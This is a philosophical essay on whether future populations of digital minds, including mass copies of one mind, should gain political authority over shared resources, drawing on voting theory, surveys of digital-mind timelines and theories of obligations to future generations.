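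Selection may nevertheless affect the opinions of digital minds more directly than it has affected ours. Genes probably don't carry a belief that cities are better than forests, but an exact copy of a mind would inherit that belief. If minds that held it copied themselves slightly more often than others did, the belief could spread to billions of minds without any of them having thought about it. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that cities are better, though our love of forests wouldn't be any more reliable.

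### The people behind the numbers

The people themselves still matter just as much. Once 8.4 trillion builders exist, there are 8.4 trillion sets of interests to consider, regardless of why their ancestors had so many children. Bostrom's joyless workers would also have interests, including in more rest and better company, even if selection had left them wanting neither. His unconscious programs would have no interests, however many of them there were.

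The builders' origin doesn't cancel their political rights either. Elections don't discount votes from large families, and it would be unjust if they did.

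## Copies and manufactured majorities

Someone who could copy digital minds could quickly create voters who share their views, whereas parents must wait about 18 years for their children to vote, and the children may vote the other way. Suppose a digital mind named Iris is alone in wanting to build over a wilderness that 8 billion people want to keep. A week before the vote, she rents enough computers to run 8 trillion copies of herself. Each copy remembers the same past and sincerely wants to build. If every copy has a vote, Iris's side outnumbers the other by a thousand to one.

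### How quickly digital minds could multiply

Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone with suitable hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. As long as digital minds earn enough to pay for the computers they run on, their numbers can keep growing, and changes that would take a human population centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) expect that developing emulations of human brains or advanced successors of current AI systems would take vastly more computing power than running them, so their makers could profit by running them in large numbers.

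In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 whether and when digital minds might exist. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and considered only those that could be benefited or harmed at least about as much as a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that they will ever exist. The median chance that they will exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

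The median for 2040 was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the academics and 15% among the forecasters.

The survey also asked how long after the first digital mind it would take for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. (Respondents had to assume that the first would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.)

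| Combined welfare capacity | Median answer | Mean answer, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

On the median answer, digital minds would go from matching the welfare capacity of today's human population to having 125 times as much in a decade. The means are much higher because a few people expected growth to take centuries. The builders who doubled every 20 years needed four centuries to outnumber the forest lovers by a thousand to one.

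Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They cite a larger and more representative survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in which the median AI researcher and the median member of the American public both gave a 50% chance that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2050. That result matches the smaller survey on timing but doesn't support the forecasts of rapid growth.

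These figures estimate welfare capacity, not the number of minds. Caviola and Saad left open how to count digital minds because they could not find a suitable rule for deciding where one ends and another begins. One respondent imagined all of an AI company's data centres sharing a single experience. A welfare capacity equal to that of a billion humans could therefore belong to a billion minds, with a billion votes in an election, or to a single mind with one vote.

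### One vote shared among copies

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds became an enormous majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including over welfare payments and property law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same difficulty. Digital beings with moral standing seem to deserve political representation, but "one AI instance, one vote" would give most of the power to whichever of them copied themselves fastest.

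Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if humans could reproduce like this. If people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, we would probably limit how many they made, perhaps by issuing permits or by making parents deposit money for each child's upkeep. If people could duplicate themselves, we would change our constitutions so that nobody could win elections by paying for the most clones, for example by making people share their voting power with their copies.

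Suppose Iris makes only 999 copies. Each of the 1,000 Irises would have a thousandth of a vote, so if they all vote to build, they count as one voter, as she did before. With 8 trillion copies she would still have only one vote against 8 billion, so copying herself would no longer help her win.

Sharing one vote seems fair on the day of the copying, but less so once the copies have led separate lives. Ten years later, one runs a school, another designs bridges and a third studies forests. Now 600 of them want to build and 400 want to keep the forest, so they cast 0.6 votes for one side and 0.4 for the other. Each has her own work, friends and opinions, but her vote counts for a thousandth of her neighbour's because of how she came into existence. Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg, and nobody thinks they should get half a vote each. Sharing a vote also invites abuse, since anyone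 who made 999 copies of Iris without her consent would take away 99.9% of her vote.

A parliament could give copies full votes once they had become different enough, but officials would have to inspect their minds to check whether they had. Iris could also make her copies differ in ways that didn't affect the election, such as by giving each a different taste in music.

A waiting period would be simpler, but it is hard to say how long it should be. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a copy would finish an 18-year wait in less than a week if it were measured by her own experience. If it were measured by the calendar, the wait would feel to her like 18,000 years.

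### What counts as one person

Someone has to be able to count copies, whether they share a vote or wait for one. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that "one person, one vote" relies on people being separate and easy to count, as humans are because each has one more or less continuous body. An artificial person might split into any number of duplicates, merge them again, or go back to a saved version of itself. Suppose Iris splits into 1,000 copies on Monday, they vote on Tuesday, and they merge on Wednesday. An official would count 1,000 voters on Tuesday but only one on Sunday or Thursday.

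Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four options if AI systems that feel nothing could be persons on Rawls's political conception:

- *Revise*: add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's conception, while still trying to avoid disputed philosophical doctrines.
- *Reject*: replace it with a conception that openly relies on such doctrines.
- *Extend*: accept these systems as persons on the same terms as human beings.
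- *Rethink*: accept them as persons, but work out afresh what such different kinds of person owe one another.

They tentatively favour Rethink. Revise and Reject would keep unfeeling systems out of the electorate but would not solve the counting problem, because minds with feelings could also split and merge. Extend would apply a rule made for humans to voters it does not fit. Rethink is more promising, though it does not yet include a rule for how many votes Iris should have.

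Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also raise the possibility that humans and artificial persons could live under separate constitutions and deal with each other somewhat as nations do. The relative size of the two groups would then matter less, just as Tuvalu and India each have one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. But the artificial persons would still have to decide how to count themselves.

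### Voting rules that ignore duplicates

A similar problem already exists on the internet, where one person can open many accounts. A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by casting extra votes, and it satisfies participation if nobody gains by not voting. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies all the rules that meet both conditions and treat every option alike. When there are two options, the most responsive of these rules chooses the one everyone prefers if they all agree, and otherwise tosses a coin. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) notes that this rule tosses a coin even when the vote is 100 to 1. It would do the same if 8 trillion people wanted to build and one didn't.

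A short proof in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows why majorities don't matter under rules with both properties. The proof covers rules that don't use chance and voters who are never indifferent between two options. Suppose a new voter has the same preferences as Iris. If the rule is false-name-proof, the extra vote can't make the result better for Iris. If it satisfies participation, the extra vote can't make the result worse for the new voter. Since their preferences are identical, the result must stay the same. Repeating this step shows that the result can depend on which preferences people have, but not on how many people have them.

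Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that, if voters may rank the options in any order, no such rule can treat all the options alike. Some rules work when people are choosing which of several projects to approve and their opinion of each project doesn't depend on the others. Under one, a project goes ahead if a single person votes for it, so one builder could have the forest cleared. Under another, a project needs everyone's vote, so one forest lover could save it.

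The results are better if extra votes cost something. Suppose each voter values winning at 1 and an extra vote costs *c*. Under Wagman and Conitzer's rule, if both sides have some votes, a side that leads by *d* votes wins with probability ½ + *cd*, up to a maximum of 1. Another vote raises a side's chance by at most *c*, so it is never worth buying. If *c* is 0.15, a side leading 3 to 2 has a 65% chance of winning, and a side leading 5 to 2 has a 95% chance. In a large electorate the result is rarely close enough for chance to matter, so the majority almost always wins.

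This fails if allies can share the cost. With two voters on each side, two builders could each buy an extra vote for 0.15. Their chance of winning would rise from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 to each. Wagman and Conitzer found a rule that prevents this, but it gives majorities much less influence. If an extra vote costs 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, the rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in very large electorates.

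Copies of Iris would make very good allies for her, and each new one might cost very little to make. Unlike a fake account, which a rule can ignore without wronging anyone, a copy may have as much at stake as the original. A rule that ignores Iris's copies because they agree with her must also ignore strangers who reached the same opinion independently.

### Whether a copy adds experience

Someone might reply that 1,000 copies in exactly the same state share only one experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls this view Unification and defends the alternative, Duplication, on which two identical brains have two experiences. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would not add any pain, so concern about pain would give us no reason to avoid making a million copies. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly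 occurs somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nothing we did could cause or prevent any pain, which is very hard to believe.

Zuboff, the one explicit supporter of Unification whom Bostrom found, imagines two identical brains on an operating table. A surgeon swaps them piece by piece until each has taken the other's place. Zuboff argues that there was no point at which you moved across the table, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there could be two streams of experience throughout, whatever we say about which of them is you. This seems right, and it makes Duplication the better view.

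Bostrom also asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines engineers splitting every wire and component of a conscious computer lengthwise, with insulation between the halves. The same signals still flow, but each half could now respond to different inputs without affecting the other, so there are two streams of experience. If the engineers did this only partially, he argues, the number of experiences might not be a whole number.

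He leaves open how many people there would be, because one person might have two identical experiences at once. So a thousand copies could suffer a thousand times as much as Iris even if an election counted them as one voter.

### Interests, votes and support for a value

The case for counting the copies' interests is strong. Under the two principles of non-discrimination that Shulman and Bostrom use, beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. So if pain is bad for Iris, it is just as bad for each of her copies.

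An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out that the principle about materials applies only to beings with the same experience. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living neurons could accept the principle and still deny that the copies have interests. But that person would also deny that Iris has interests, so this is no reason to treat copies differently from originals.

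Equal moral status does not guarantee an equal vote, since children have equal status but cannot vote. The best reason to give copies votes is that they live under the laws and can form their own opinions about them. The strongest objection is that whoever could afford the most copies could buy an election. Limiting how many copies people may make would address this objection without reducing existing people's votes to fractions. It would restrict reproductive freedom, but the garden-waste example suggests that we would accept this if reproduction were that easy. If trillions of copies already existed, a limit would come too late, and sharing votes temporarily might be the least bad choice.

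Copying Iris adds no support for her values, because the judgments of identical copies have a correlation of 1, so any number of copies counts as one independent judge. If the correlation fell to 0.5 after years of living apart, 1,000 copies would count as about two. Someone who thinks satisfied preferences add value could still say that the copies, like the fourteen-star minds, would make a built-over future better, but that is a claim about the copies' interests.

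Copies who changed their minds would be better evidence, like the city lovers who came to prefer the forest after ten years there. Copies even have an advantage over the city lovers because they all started out the same, so any consistent difference between a group sent to forests and a group sent to cities must come from how they spent those years. That difference would still only show how minds like Iris's respond.

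### Dividing resources instead of counting votes

Shulman and Bostrom propose a way for humans and digital minds to live together without either group taking everything. They compare giving all resources to humans, all to digital minds that turn resources into well-being much more efficiently, and 99.99% to the digital minds with 0.01% to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the 99.99% split is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that for humans it may be more than 90% as good as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich.

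The 90% figure is doubtful. Suppose the economy grew to a million times its present size. With a 0.01% share, humans would have a hundred times today's total wealth; with all of it, they would have a million times. If every tenfold increase were worth the same to them, the small share would give them two increases out of six, or a third of the gain. So the figure requires either that the economy grow far more than this or that extra wealth soon make little difference. The *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* post notes that Bostrom himself has suggested elsewhere that there may be expensive new ways to make human lives much better.

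The split also isn't derived from population sizes. With 8 billion humans and 8 trillion digital minds, humans would be about 0.1% of the population, and each human would get about a tenth of an equal share. With 800 trillion digital minds, each human would get about ten times an equal share. The proposal is attractive because people who disagree about how much numbers matter can all do fairly well.

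In the wilderness case, whether a 0.01% share is enough depends on how much there is to divide. On Earth alone, 0.01% of the land is about half the size of Belgium, far too small for a continent of forest. But if digital minds used most of the Sun's energy, a 0.01% share would easily cover all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and humans could keep every forest on the planet. Dividing resources can't settle every disagreement, however. Someone who thinks nobody should create miserable minds won't be satisfied with a ban that covers only 0.01% of the universe. Shulman and Bostrom would therefore include measures against creating such lives in any compromise.

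The hardest part is making the arrangement last, since a large majority of digital minds could later vote to take the remaining 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of happy digital minds who want to preserve it and who would design their successors to want the same. They acknowledge that it may be wrong to engineer someone's preferences to ensure their consent, and that many people would object to genetically engineering human children this way. They answer that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences and has no natural default to use, and that a carefully designed mind might not suffer the inner conflict that an engineered human might.

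Bradley and Saad are more worried, arguing that the usual ways of making AI systems safe, such as confining them, watching them and modifying their goals, could seriously wrong any system that deserves moral consideration. They see a strong presumption against creating such systems until we know how to treat them ethically.

Even if engineering the majority were permissible, its votes could not be evidence that the arrangement was fair. If Iris made 8 trillion copies of herself to vote for her city, we would say she had rigged the election. Humans who made 8 trillion minds to vote for the human share would be doing much the same thing.

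Shulman and Bostrom's better argument for protecting that share is that most people already think it acceptable to support minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly and disabled people. That argument would apply whether or not the digital majority agreed with it. A majority free to reconsider might reject it and take the 0.01%, but human minorities already face a similar risk wherever a majority can change the constitution.

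## Whether the present generation has a better claim

If the descendants' greater numbers don't give their values authority, it doesn't follow that the values of people alive today should prevail by default, because the living may have a bad argument too. Only the living can decide what happens to the wilderness, but that power doesn't give their values authority. Nor can they claim that their values have purer origins, since upbringing and selection shaped those values as well.

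### Hanson's challenge

Hanson thinks the living should expect their values to change, as their ancestors' values did. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson argued this to the AI researcher Katja Grace. Hanson says values have changed on almost every subject people care about, including family, work and religion. Farmers, for example, needed more obedience and hierarchy than foragers did, and people have partly returned to foragers' ways as they have grown richer. He expects such changes to continue with or without AI. Any descendants might forget what matters to us, and our ancestors took the same risk by letting us exist. He doubts that trying to reduce this risk is feasible or fair, since we let our children choose some things for themselves.

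Keeping our descendants' values fixed would also take a great deal of control. Hanson (2012), commenting on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the risks of AI, uses the term "value totalitarians" for central powers that try to prevent unwanted changes in values by controlling everything related to values. To keep the values of AI systems fixed, either every team building them would have to agree on good values, or the first team to succeed would have to stop all the others. Hanson is wary of the power this would require, though he admits the option deserves consideration. In the wilderness case, guaranteeing that people still loved the forest in the year 50,000 would mean controlling schools, religions and family sizes until then, and stopping people like Iris from copying themselves.

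The person who republished Hanson's comment online replied that developers shape an AI system's values whatever they build, and that a blindfold wouldn't change this. That seems right about the systems a team builds itself, but it doesn't address Hanson's worry about a team that has to stop everyone else.

### A future that serves nothing we value

Grace replied that it would be bad if most of the long-term future went to value systems that produced nothing she thinks is good. She imagined a world where nothing happens except a number in a ledger getting bigger. She didn't know exactly what she fundamentally cared about, but was fairly sure such a world would lack it.

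Hanson asked how general the things we want to preserve should be. Someone who loves a hip hop song might not mind losing it if people still enjoy hip hop, losing hip hop if they still enjoy music, or even losing music if they enjoy something equally difficult and expressive. He could find no principle for where to stop. Grace answered that you have a reason to preserve whatever you do value.

The same question arises about the forest. If a woman loves that particular forest, she loses everything she cares about when the builders arrive. If she loves wild nature, she loses a continent of it. If she mainly wants people to have something beautiful that rewards a lifetime of study, a continent of fine buildings might satisfy her. The ledger world would satisfy none of these values. Hanson's question makes it hard to say how bad the built-over future would be by her standards, but it doesn't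 show that her standards are irrelevant.

### Whether the Greeks would be glad

Much of the appeal of Hanson's position comes from our relief that the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this relief is a poor test. Like the city lovers raised under policy Q, almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If we accidentally created a future full of beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered.

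Carlsmith thinks a better first question is how the Greeks themselves, after careful reflection, would feel about having left our values so different from theirs. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If we could have convinced him that he was wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own lights. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who also debated Hanson, expects most people from the past would likewise come to accept most of our values. Hanson pointed to things many of them would still mind, such as our neglect of their gods and our talking back to authority.

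Hanson also believes that argument has had little to do with how values changed, which creates a problem for him. If the Greeks would be horrified by our values even after full reflection, their failure to control us was bad by their standards, and it is unclear why we should follow their example. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be. But he is still uncomfortable about controlling future people's values, and thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem.

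### Judging without controlling

Grace's judgment and Carlsmith's discomfort both make sense if judging a future is different from having a right to control it. For example, people can think a neighbour's orange door is ugly without having a right to repaint it.

People can judge only by their own values. Even someone who defers to the descendants does so because they already value fairness or modesty. So it is not improper for the living to call the built-over future worse, or for the descendants to call the forested one worse.

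In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith asks what people with different values owe each other. Clippy is an imaginary AI that would kill everyone to turn their atoms into paperclips. Carlsmith contrasts it with humans who love paperclips but are kind, cooperative and meticulously law-abiding. They fill their own garages and warehouses with paperclips and leave everyone else alone. Liberal societies tolerate stranger hobbies than this, and wanting to stop it would be what he calls a meddling preference, meaning a preference about what other people do with what is properly theirs.

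He then supposes that these people have large families, work hard and trade honestly until they are more powerful than all other groups combined. Everyone else keeps their rights and has plenty of space, but most of the resources of the future become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder or theft. In his view, people may defend themselves against aggressors by force, but would become aggressors themselves if they used force against people who merely want different things. They may still compete with those people peacefully. He compares this contest to two countries racing to settle empty territory, and asks whether it all comes down to "land use", which he adds is a very big deal.

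The wilderness dispute is about land use. On Carlsmith's view, forest lovers could write books about wolves, take their children camping and argue with the builders, but they couldn't forbid builders to have children. But boundaries are harder to draw between generations than between neighbours, because later people will live on the same land. A natural extension of this view would give each generation authority over the land during its own time. Our wish that nobody build there in the year 50,000 would then be a meddling preference. However, clearing the forest now would settle the matter for the people living then just as firmly as forbidding them to build.

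The living can show restraint and still influence the future. In *On the abolition of man*, Carlsmith argues against C. S. Lewis that people can shape the values of future generations without being tyrants. He compares creating Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who wants only paperclips, with breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps. Only altering Alice's brain overrides anyone's existing wishes, and Bob is as free as anyone else to decide what to do. Carlsmith recognises that this distinction has limits, since a dictator who filled the future with happy, loyal copies of himself would override nobody's earlier wishes either. But if the living stepped back completely, chance, selection and other people would shape the future's values instead, and Carlsmith sees no reason to think these are always better.

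### Paternalism towards people not yet born

The living might want to protect the forest for the descendants' own good. Bengtson argues that this can be paternalism even though the descendants don't exist yet. He uses the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's standard definition, which says that you treat someone paternalistically if you interfere with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because you think it will be good for them. Bengtson's example of compulsory military service for people born after a certain date fits this definition because the service is meant to improve their characters.

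In *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People* (2019), Bengtson sets three conditions for a choice to be paternalistic towards a future person. The choice must not prevent the person from existing, the person must be able to make it later without significant disadvantage, and there must not be significant uncertainty about what they will prefer. Suppose the living write a ban on building into the constitution because they think forests are good for people. Their descendants could easily decide about the land themselves, so the ban meets the second condition. But it may well change who is born, and nobody knows what people will prefer in the year 50,000. By this test, the ban could be paternalistic towards people born in the next few decades but probably not towards remote descendants.

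That doesn't make it acceptable to decide for people whenever we know nothing about them. *Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that the less we know about what future people will want, the less right we have to decide how they live. The two positions are compatible, since the same ignorance may mean that a ban isn't paternalistic and still make it harder to justify.

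Whether a ban is paternalistic also depends on its motive. Most of the 8 billion want the forest to exist for its own sake, so if they banned building for that reason, the ban wouldn't be paternalistic. Their descendants might still object that they had no say. Bengtson discusses a democracy that takes some options away from later generations because it doesn't trust them to choose wisely. On the all-subjected principle, which he rejects, that democracy seems to commit a democratic wrong as well as a paternalistic one, and better motives would remove only the paternalistic one.

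Builders can be paternalistic too. If some people alive today cleared the forest as a favour to descendants who could clear it themselves, they would be making a choice they could have left to those descendants.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson thought that each generation should govern itself. In 1789 he proposed to James Madison that every law, including the constitution, should expire after 19 years. He took the figure from mortality tables, which suggested that about half the adults alive when a law was passed would be dead by then.

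Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, reviews the objections to expiring laws. Madison and others thought that such laws would cause instability and discourage long-term investment. People also need working institutions to change the rules, so a lasting constitution can help later generations govern themselves.

Jefferson's proposal works best if one generation leaves as the next arrives, but real generations overlap. Rose points out that people born just after a law is passed are outnumbered for decades by people who were already alive. Suppose everyone lives to 80 and votes from the age of 18, and the same number of people are born every year. When a law expires after 19 years, about 69% of voters will be people who could have voted on it the first time, and fewer than 2% will have been born since. People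 born after the law passed won't be a majority of voters until 49 years after its passage.

The limit is also unfair to opponents of building in the wilderness case. A ban on building would need renewing every 19 years, or about 3,840 times in 73,000 years. Even if each vote had a 99.9% chance of renewing the ban, independently of the others, the forest would have about a 2% chance of surviving them all. The builders need to win only once, because the buildings would remain after the law authorising them expired.

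Jefferson's underlying principle, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", deals with this better than his limit does. A usufruct is a right to use someone else's property without using it up. People with that right could walk in the forest and cut some of its timber, but they couldn't replace it with a city.

### Trustees of later decisions

In *Representing Future Generations*, Thompson (2010) wants the living to act as trustees of the democratic process, making sure that later citizens can still control their own collective decisions. The less demanding version of his principle requires each generation to leave its successors at least as much capacity to decide as it has. He compares this to John Locke's rule that someone who takes land should leave "enough, and as good" for others. The more demanding version requires a generation to increase its successors' control as far as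 it can without starting to lose control over its own decisions.

Unlike a proxy, a trustee of this kind doesn't have to guess what later people will value. Thompson says we can't be confident that they will want national parks and green spaces, but we can assume that they will need some way to decide.

For the same reason, it is unclear what the trustee should do about the forest. People can hold elections just as well on a built-over continent, so if the trustee protects only the democratic process, the living may build. But the 8 billion can choose between a forest and a city, and once they build, nobody after them can. If the capacity to decide includes having options to choose from, building reduces that capacity for later citizens. Thompson's concern about laws with irreversible effects, including spoiled "environmental treasures", supports this broader reading, though the reading makes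 the trustee's job much larger than protecting elections.

Thompson also allows constraints that help a majority reach a settled and informed judgment. For example, a rule could allow building only after votes in favour in three successive 19-year periods. Suppose each vote had a 1% chance of favouring building, independently of the others. The forest would last about 1,900 years on average if one vote were enough, but about 19 million if three in a row were required. If each vote had a 60% chance of favouring building, three in a row would take only about 170 years on average. The rule would protect the forest from a passing enthusiasm for building without giving forest lovers a permanent veto.

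A trustee would try to preserve the elections of the 8 trillion even if they wanted a small priesthood to rule them, so the role isn't completely neutral. Rose argues that something like this is unavoidable. If we refused to impose any values on later people so that they could determine their own lives, we would be imposing the value of self-determination, and they might be happy with less choice. A generation that we left completely free could also bind the one after it. He recommends "reflective paternalism", which means accepting that we will affect later people whatever we do and taking their future right to self-determination into account now. This is sensible, but it gives the living responsibility for later people's choices rather than authority over their values.

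### Attachment to what already exists

In lectures at Oxford in 2015, which presented draft material for his book *Why Worry about Future Generations?*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that our existing attachments give us reasons of love, interest, value and reciprocity to care what happens after we die. We love humanity and want the things we value to continue. Without such attachments, he thinks, it isn't clear how much reason we would have to care whether humanity survives.

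Scheffler calls this disposition conservative, though he doesn't mean it politically. He draws on G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose the forest is worth 5 units and a city in its place would be worth 10. Someone who only maximises value would be as happy to make this exchange as to gain something worth 5 units without losing anything, because the total rises by 5 either way. Cohen thought we should regret destroying a particular valuable thing even when something better replaces it.

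Scheffler also distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it. You may think that many antique rugs are valuable, but if one of them has been in your family for generations, you have reasons to look after it that you don't have for the others. The living can have reasons of this kind to protect the forest. They can't have them for a city that nobody has built, because Scheffler thinks that attachment requires acquaintance. (That could also weaken their claim to the forest, since most of them will never see it.)

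If nobody can undo the choice, Scheffler's view gives the living a strong reason not to build, though other reasons could outweigh it. But after a thousand years of living in the city, people will have the same kind of reason to protect it from anyone who wants to plant trees there, so the view gives forests no lasting advantage over cities. Each generation has special reasons to care for what it inherited, and none has to treat another's attachments as the standard of what is good.

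In her review of Scheffler's book, Greaves objected to one reading of his reasons of interest. She thought it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give much weight to how future generations improve our own lives when the welfare of quadrillions of people is at stake. This objection is serious if attachment competes with people's basic interests, but it is much weaker in the wilderness case, where nobody's comfort depends on the result.

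### What keeping options open favours

Carlsmith thinks that humanity should become far wiser before making any irrevocable choice about its long-term future. Because that future is so long, waiting would lose little of its value. Suppose we are 60% confident that the city would be better than the forest. If it is better, it adds one unit of value per century for the next 730 centuries, and if it is worse, it subtracts one unit per century. Building the city now has an expected value of 0.2 × 730, or 146 units. If we could find out which was better by waiting a century, we would build only if the city was better, and the expected value would be 0.6 × 729, or about 437 units. If we waited a century, learned nothing and then built the city, we would lose only a fifth of a unit in expected value.

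This is a good argument for waiting if there is something to find out. It is weaker if people simply value different things, because a century of study may only show more clearly that they disagree.

Waiting also suits some values better than others. While the descendants keep their options open, the forest lovers have their forest and the builders have only permission to build later. If every generation had to leave both options to the next, or had only Jefferson's right of use, nobody could ever build and the forest lovers would get everything they wanted. A rule like the three successive votes avoids this by allowing building at some point, but whoever sets the number of votes must decide how bad losing the forest would be compared with going without the city.

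The same bias appears in other decisions. Nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of digital mind without killing it, so a rule of keeping options open would favor delay. Delay suits people who fear creating miserable minds better than it suits people who think every happy life makes the world better. The forum essay on intergenerational meddling recommends that we act like gardeners, who tend the soil without knowing what will bloom, rather than architects. But gardeners also pull up weeds, which requires them to judge which plants are weeds.
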